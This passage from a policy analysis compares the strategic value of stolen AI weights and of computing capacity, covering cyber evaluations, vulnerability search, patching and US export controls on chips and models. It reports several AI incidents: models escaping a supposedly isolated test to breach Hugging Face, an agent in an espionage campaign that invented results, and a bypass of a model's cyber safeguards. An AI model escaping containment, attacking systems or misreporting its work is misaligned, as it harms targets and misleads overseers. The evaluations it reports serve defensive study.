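The thief may not get even that reduction. Many of the savings come from smaller models that match older large ones, or from models trained to reason in fewer tokens, and both require new weights. Someone running the same stolen weights benefits only from cheaper chips and better serving software. The thief can distil the weights into a smaller model, but anyone content with moderate performance can download an open one. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, open models offered the best value at low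 and middling cost, while closed models mostly held the top scores, so stealing is most attractive at the high end of performance, where models are also the most expensive to run.

### Better weights as a substitute for chips

The calculations so far have compared stealing a model with training the same one. But a state that steals weights may never have intended to train that model. It might otherwise have kept using an older or free model, in which case the stolen one can save it money on every task.

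According to Ord, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on tests of software engineering and science. Suppose a state spends $5 billion over six months running a model like o3, then steals one like GPT-5 that costs the same per token. For the same $5 billion, it can now do work that would have cost $15 billion with the old model, so the theft is worth $10 billion in computing alone. A group that spends $200,000 over the same period gains $400,000. In this example, the weights are worth more to a thief who spends more on running them, the opposite of what one might infer from Ord's 1 percent figure.

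As with other uses of stolen weights, the advantage lasts only until the state could get an equally good model without stealing it. The choice of model can greatly change how many agents a stock of chips can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. The efficient models would not do the same work as the frontier models, so a state would have to decide which tasks need the best weights. For the other tasks, it could use open models that anyone can download and run at least ten times as many agents.

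## Which asset matters in cyber attack and defence

Researchers have measured cyber operations more thoroughly than most uses of AI, including how much better the newest models are and how much a model gains from running for longer. An attacker may need to succeed only once to break into a network, which favours the best weights. Repairing a whole country's software depends on the volume of work done, which favours inference capacity. The measurements partly support this division, but defenders also benefit from the best models, and some attackers depend on volume.

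### How much the best model adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network, works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

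Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, finished the first network in three of ten attempts.

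Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent could easily finish three times in one set of ten and six in another. But two competing companies reached this level in the same month, so neither was alone at it for long.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind the best can handle tasks only about 40 percent as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, but AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it cannot say whether progress has sped up for good. If it has, stolen weights will lose their value for cyber operations even sooner.

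In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished six and seven times. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model, averaged 11 steps.

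The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24. On average, the leading American models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 achieved it on none.

The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. The results are a better guide to what a government could do with its own copy of the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had a deliberate route through it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company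 networks once somebody has given it access.

### Whether more attempts can replace a better model

If K3's true success rate is one in ten, 12 independent attempts would give it about a 72 percent chance of at least one success, roughly the same as the best American model's chance in a single attempt. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. And attempts on a real network are not independent, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

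Current models are also fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on more realistic networks and found that they completed a fair share of the tasks but varied greatly from run to run, struggled with long operations and left warning signals when they faced defences. A state that wants to enter one well-guarded network may get only a few chances, so it has good reason to use the best model it can get. When a state searches a copy of a program for flaws, however, the program's owner never sees the failed attempts, so repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model much more easily. K3 failed on all 41 flaws, but that result is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 7 percent, so it does not rule out success through repeated attempts.

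Some weaker models seem to get stuck, however. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the simulated network up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, but a full run cost only $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. An operator could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but that would help little if every run stopped at the same obstacle.

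On easier tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. At those prices, a defender could run about 45 times as many routine checks with V4-Pro for the same money. Prices do not measure computing use exactly, because they also reflect profit margins and subsidies.

### What longer runs add

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much models gain from a larger token budget. They gave older and newer models far more tokens or steps than evaluators usually allow, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates kept rising, and newer models gained more than older ones. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and the average run cost about $10.

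Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the returns diminish quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The United States has about seven times China's computing power. Using all of this advantage to lengthen each attempt would add about 2.8 doublings, or about 15 points. If the United States instead kept the budget per attempt the same and worked on seven times as many similar targets, it would have about seven times as many successes.

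A large stock of chips is therefore much more useful for covering many systems than for working longer on one. The best weights help with both, since newer models get more from each additional token. Longer runs help most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

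Long runs can also waste money. AISI and Irregular divided the cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. This cost per success fell at first as they raised the budget, because short runs rarely succeeded. It then rose because the extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake. Once the cost per success starts to rise, an operator does better to start again or move on to another target.

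### Attacks outside the laboratory

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites this figure and the NCSC's finding that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. No public model had yet finished the whole attack. At £65 per attempt, the computing for a hundred attempts on each of 30 organisations would cost less than £200,000, which almost any state could afford.

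In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its commercial coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

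The attackers used Anthropic's service, so they did not need their own weights or chips, but this also let Anthropic detect them. A group running its own copy of K3 today would escape such monitoring. The campaign probably had enough computing power. The agent overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them, and each additional target would have meant more checking.

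Another incident showed that stronger models can break into a live network. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Although the attacking models had better weights, Hugging Face could run a weaker model on systems it knew, without asking anybody for access.

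### Why defenders have to find almost everything

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that whether cyber conflict favours the attacker depends on how hard both sides look for flaws. As Murphy and Stone summarise the result in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), more investment helps the attacker when both sides invest little and helps the defender when both invest a lot. The usual argument for the attacker's advantage is that the defender has to find every flaw and the attacker only one. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches long enough can in principle find them all.

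Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance, *x*, of finding any one of them. On average, the attacker then knows of 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*) flaws that the defender has missed. That is 9 flaws when each side finds a tenth of them, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine tenths. If each side finds 99 percent, the average falls to about one, but the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

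So defence may get worse before it gets better as both sides use more AI, and the defender has to be very thorough to benefit. Murphy and Stone mention that an attacker often needs several flaws to do serious damage, which helps the defender, but that real systems keep changing and even repairs can introduce new flaws, which helps the attacker.

The calculation also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can remove most of what the attacker would have found. If the attacker has a better model, it may find flaws that the defender's model always misses, however often the defender runs it. A defender therefore needs good weights as well as inference capacity, and a few months of exclusive access to the best model can be valuable.

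### Searching for flaws on a large scale

Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and a count of fixed bugs does not show how many an attacker could have used or how many the developers would have found without the model. Still, the developers fixed the bugs as well as finding them, and fixing is harder to speed up by that much.

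Automated repair is older than Mythos Preview. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. A month before the challenge ended, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

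In a month-long British pilot closer to ordinary defensive work, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their code, according to Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026). The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the pilot, which the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes as part of an effort to apply frontier AI safely across the public sector. The teams found 407 vulnerabilities and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per vulnerability, according to Leodex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K*. The token bill excludes staff time, which probably cost much more. The organisations fixed every critical vulnerability.

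### Whether the bigger spender wins

Results like these led some commentators to conclude in spring 2026 that security now depends on using more computation than the attacker. Rosa Del Mar's digest of the argument (2026) says it would be weakened by evidence that returns diminish quickly or that the tests are too unrealistic to apply to real systems. AISI's work provides some evidence of both, since success rises only with the logarithm of the budget and the simulated networks have no defenders.

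The outspending argument is most convincing for a search through a large body of software. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so one such run on each of a million programs would cost $85 million. The same sum would rent about 6,500 H100s for ten months at the rate of $1.78 per hour given earlier. A thief with 25 chips would have far too few, but 6,500 is less than half of 1 percent of China's stock. The American advantage in chips would make little difference, because both countries could easily carry out a search of this size.

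The advantage would matter if each program needed a hundred runs. The search would then cost $8.5 billion, equivalent to using about 650,000 H100s for ten months. That is more than a third of China's computing power but only about 5 percent of America's. China could still search its most important systems that thoroughly, but it would have to give up much more of its other work to search everything.

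Repairing the flaws would take more people than either search. Suppose the search finds five real flaws in each of the million programs, and a programmer needs half a day to check and repair each one. The repairs would take 2.5 million working days, or about ten months for 12,500 programmers. At $500 a day for each programmer, they would cost $1.25 billion, nearly 15 times as much as a single search. Models can write many of the repairs, but somebody still has to check that a change to a hospital's software does not stop the hospital from working.

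Software makers also cannot protect customers who do not install their patches. Murphy and Stone give the example of WannaCry, malicious software that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. They also describe how the credit agency Equifax missed one old application when it patched a critical flaw in March 2017. Intruders got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans during the 76 days they went undetected. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

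Both companies could have avoided the damage without a better model or more chips. Murphy and Stone call such companies "trailing-edge organizations", and the British figures they cite suggest there are many. Only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. When attackers can study a published security fix and use AI to prepare an attack quickly, finding vulnerabilities faster may leave these organisations worse off for a time. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the British government is preparing for a possible "vulnerability patch wave".

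Many of these organisations have escaped so far because attackers did not think them worth the trouble. If an attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour and brings in $500 on average, a criminal will not attempt it. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the same organisation becomes a good target. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks, because the need for skilled people has been the main limit on their number. Attackers do not need the best weights to exploit basic mistakes, and a free model may be enough. They do need to run many attacks, so more inference capacity benefits the attacker in this part of cyber conflict.

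One defensive task, watching networks for intruders, needs inference capacity continuously. The NCSC's plan for national cyber defence, described by Futurescot, includes AI agents that look for weaknesses and others that detect and contain breaches as they happen. Such agents would have to run constantly. A state could buy this monitoring for its ministries and power companies, but thousands of small organisations would have to connect their systems before the national stock of chips could help protect them.

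The prevailing view among experts surveyed for *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) was that AI would continue to help attackers more than defenders, but that the gap would narrow. In the paper's own tests, AI agents were poor at flexible planning and at using specialised tools, both of which are especially important for defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this weakness may already matter less than slow patching.

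The time defenders have to prepare depends on how long the best weights stay out of attackers' reach. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The shorter lag may not hold for Mythos Preview, which made a larger jump. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with comparable cyber abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

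Defenders who can repair their software at Firefox's pace can fix a great deal even in the shorter of these periods. But Equifax took almost five months to deal with a flaw it already knew about, and Moonshot published the weights of K3 less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 can occasionally complete AISI's simulated attack.

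## What export controls should restrict: chips, remote access or models

No government can recall K3 now that its weights are public. A state that wants to hold a rival back has to act earlier, by restricting chipmaking equipment, chips, the rental of chips in other countries, the transfer of weights, or the use of models through their developers' services. The United States has issued rules or orders on all of these since 2022. Most come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence.

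### Chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit a rival's future inference capacity. They work slowly because a country that cannot get the best machines can still run all the chips it already has. BIS aimed its October 2022 and October 2023 rules at both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. New rules in December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

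Much chipmaking equipment comes from companies outside the United States, such as ASML. The United States can restrict its export through foreign direct product rules, which cover a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology or software.

China has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. According to Anthropic, Chinese chipmakers still benefit from gaps in the controls on older deep ultraviolet machines and their servicing. A chip designer can also do without these machines by ordering from a foreign factory under another company's name, as Huawei did with TSMC. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways a factory can show otherwise. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the change will immediately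 disrupt some designers in friendly countries such as Israel.

### Why a chip can be weak at training and strong at inference

Early chip controls focused on how fast a chip can calculate and how fast it can exchange data with other chips, both of which matter most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within these limits. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly 15 percent of the H100's rate. But Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that the chip's memory is larger than the H100's (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.4).

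Memory speed matters more for inference than for training because the chip does less calculation with each weight it reads. Suppose each weight takes one byte and needs two operations per token. In training, the chip reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so calculation takes nearly all the time and an H20 needs almost seven times as long as an H100. In inference, a chip producing the next token for a batch of *B* workers performs only 2*B* operations for each byte it reads.

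The H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can perform nearly 600. With up to 37 workers, both chips finish calculating before the next weights arrive, so memory speed limits both. In this range the H20 is about 18 percent faster than the H100, close to the 20 percent that Somala reports for small batches. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 workers and is almost seven times as fast with 300.

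Long contexts favour the H20, because the chip must read more data from memory for every worker. A model like K3 also favours it, because the model uses different weights for different tokens, so each weight serves only a few of the workers in a batch. But the H100 is far better at processing a user's input, because a chip can process all the input tokens at once, much as in training. A method developed by DeepSeek shrinks the stored context by more than 90 percent. This lets any chip serve more people, but for shorter contexts it makes calculation speed the limit again.

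Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20 chips in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in computing speed but nearly 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. A government that measures only computing speed could therefore unknowingly let a rival build up a great deal of inference capacity.

Somala wanted to ban the H20 before that happened. He argued that controls take a year or two to have their full effect, and longer for inference because old chips remain useful. A chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a current one. China also had many GPUs left over from 2023, when dozens of companies bought them to train models and then gave up. Those GPUs are scattered among small sites, so they are unsuitable for a big training run but good enough for inference.

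He also argues, less convincingly, that China could run twice as much inference as America with a fifteenth of the hardware if it were 30 times as efficient. The figure of 30 comes from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, which cost about 27 times as much to run. But DeepSeek published R1, so American companies could use it and its methods on their much larger stock of chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

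In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. That December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory, so it is good at both training and inference. Washington was now offering China older chips and keeping the newest for itself and its partners, instead of trying to separate training from inference.

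Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers or reduce the supply for Americans. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, the government could also collect a 25 percent tariff.

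The United States approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. If admitted, they would add about a third to China's computing power.

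Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, but Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, had left as chief executive the week before. American policy still allows the sales. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has even suggested he might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in a few years, after better ones have overtaken them.

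### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang has argued for years that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. The United States would also keep the option of cutting China off later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a related argument in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

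Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the United States imposed any controls, so selling it chips would not make it stop. It cites a Chinese cloud executive who said imports would not slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, but he wanted to buy the chips, so his opinion is weak evidence. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s to protect demand for Chinese processors is better evidence, and it suggests Chinese officials agree with Huang about the effect of imports. But it also means the United States cannot make China dependent on American chips by offering to sell them. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

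The commercial argument for selling to China is weak while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new restrictions announced in November could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress replied that they would not affect total revenue, because Nvidia already had more orders than it could fill. If she is right, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers, and a ban on sales to China increases the capacity of other countries at little cost to the company.

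Selling chips to China also gives the United States little leverage. Chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working if the United States later stops sales, so the threat to stop affects only replacements and growth. By contrast, a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer in a day. If the aim is to keep China dependent, renting it chips would work better than selling them, but the United States has now decided to restrict rentals too.

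### Rented chips in other countries

As the United States tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in nearby data centres. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

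A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers.

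The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would take nearly four months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and more than five years to train a model that needed 10²⁶ operations.

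Legally, the limit does more to prevent training than inference, because BIS adds up the computing in separate data centres only if they share work over a network. A training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing a training cluster between buildings. One running copy of a model needs only a few dozen chips, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres and have 14,000 for inference.

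Renting on that scale would be difficult in Southeast Asia, though, because the same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as well as to Brazil. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Suppliers must also obtain information about a data centre's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. That makes it riskier to rent through a front company, but the supplier still relies largely on what the data centre tells it. BIS also exempts computing that a customer uses only to recommend products or content. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a company used its chips for nothing else.

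American officials may have particular trouble proving how a model was trained. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Officials cannot tell from these patterns whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. If Chinese developers stop publishing their weights, officials will lose this evidence.

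BIS claims much of this renting was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule restricted chip exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says the restriction always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the new limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

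It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to do this. For years it advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress had not passed the bill when the rule came out. BIS would hardly have needed a new law if it already had this power, and a company challenging the rule in court will probably argue this.

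The early reactions suggest that the rule matters. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping on the day the rule took effect, and the official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

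### Weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set new limits on chips and created a control on model weights under the classification ECCN 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published.

The AI Diffusion rule never took effect. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The classification remained in the regulations until the rule of November 2026 removed it.

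A control on exporting weights protects a developer's lead over free models, but it affects only people who obey it. It could stop an American company from selling a copy of its model abroad, or let the government set security conditions for a copy in a foreign data centre. It would not stop theft or distillation, since a rival can distil a model without moving its weights. Oddly, because published weights were exempt, a developer would have needed permission to send its model to one foreign customer but not to give it to the whole world. There was probably no better option, since a government cannot license a file that anyone can download.

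A limit based on training operations also becomes less meaningful as developers use more computation on each task. A developer could have exported a model trained with 10²⁵ operations without a licence, but by Ord's rough exchange rate between training and inference, that model would match one at the 10²⁶ limit if it ran for about 27 times as long on each task.

### Access to a running model

In a letter of 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide in response. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter gave no reason.

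Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that prevent its use for certain cyber tasks. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass them. The company objected that the weakness was narrow, and said that applying the same standard to every developer would in effect stop the release of new frontier models.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department lifted all the restrictions four days later. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained why it had imposed them.

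The legal basis was new and doubtful. In the letter, the department cited its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods and technology that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Treating use of the model over the internet as an export also contradicted BIS advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to every foreigner. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

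A government can, within hours, cut off a rival's access to a model with a new ability, and it can restore access just as fast. This also deprives the rival of inference capacity, because anyone who uses a model through its developer's service is using the developer's chips. But a determined rival can get in through false accounts and resellers, as the distillation campaigns showed. Checking every account holder's nationality would not solve this, because many companies build models into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an AI agent that passes on requests automatically.

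The government has since relied more on persuasion. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. The developer called this a temporary step while the two sides worked out a regular process. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concerned it, so that developers would know in advance which ones needed a licence.

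The November rule contains no such criteria, but it may restrict some access to models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wants the limit on data centres to cover customers outside China that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A data centre in Malaysia could then need a licence to rent a large cluster to a firm in Singapore that sells a Chinese company the use of a model. If BIS enforces this strictly, this chip rule could do part of what the June order did, while applying only to China and the other embargoed countries.

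### What each view recommends

Someone who thinks weights matter most and someone who thinks capacity matters most can support many of the same controls, but they would design them differently:

| Control | If weights are the main asset | If capacity is the main asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Use it to slow the training of rival models | Make it the main long-term control, and include memory |
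| Chips | Limit calculating speed and links between chips | Limit memory speed too, and include older chips |
| Rented chips | Prevent large connected clusters | Limit each country's total, connected or not |
| Weights | License exports and set security conditions for copies abroad | Give this low priority if free models are only months behind |
| Running models | Withhold the newest models while their lead lasts | Limit how much rivals can use, more than which model |

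In some respects, the American rules still better fit the view that model weights are the main strategic asset. BIS measures rented computing by its processing speed and counts data centres together only if they are connected. The December 2024 control on memory and the licence requirement for all advanced chips sent to Southeast Asia fit the view that inference capacity is the main asset.

The two views also differ on open models. Somala regards publishing a model as a transfer of technology to China if China has nothing as good. He would weigh the lead the United States gives up against how well each country could use the model. If capacity is the main asset, the United States loses less by publishing models, because it can run more copies of them. Somala is less confident of this, since he thinks China might be better at putting models to use.

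### Anthropic's case for tighter controls and Ding's reply

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, combines the two views. The company expects the United States and China to compete on the intelligence of their models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability as the economy changes. It ranks intelligence first because it expects the abilities of the best models to have the greatest effect on the balance of power and to attract customers. But it calls computing capacity essential to all four, since developers need it to train models and to serve users.

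Anthropic's policy proposals focus more on computing than the ranking would suggest. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese developers and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also calls for action against distillation and for government support of American AI exports. None of the proposals deals with the theft of weights.

The paper describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In the bad one, Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones, but China gets more out of them by adopting them faster and selling cheap services around the world. It can export its own older chips because American chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, meet much of its demand at home. This is a good argument against selling China chips, but it gives less support to ranking intelligence first, because it shows how a country with the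 second-best models could come out ahead.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from most of what it proposes. Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its models, and government support for exports would help it find customers abroad. This interest is a reason to test the assumptions behind the proposals, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the idea that the next two years will decide the competition. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Ding also rejects the claim that a military could field new abilities within weeks. In earlier research, he found that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to affect armies and economies, because organisations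 had to change how they worked.

Ding doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he thinks China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently. He also does not believe that the world will divide neatly into American and Chinese AI, since American companies such as Perplexity already offer Chinese models. He adds that a large American lead might not make AI safer, and that tighter chip controls could make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

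One reader fairly objected that Ding does not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve very fast. Cyber operations fit his argument poorly, because Firefox's developers made good use of Mythos Preview within weeks. But they already had a team, a code base and a way to send fixes to users. A ministry that has to reorganise before it can use AI workers will take longer, and extra chips will not help it much in the meantime.

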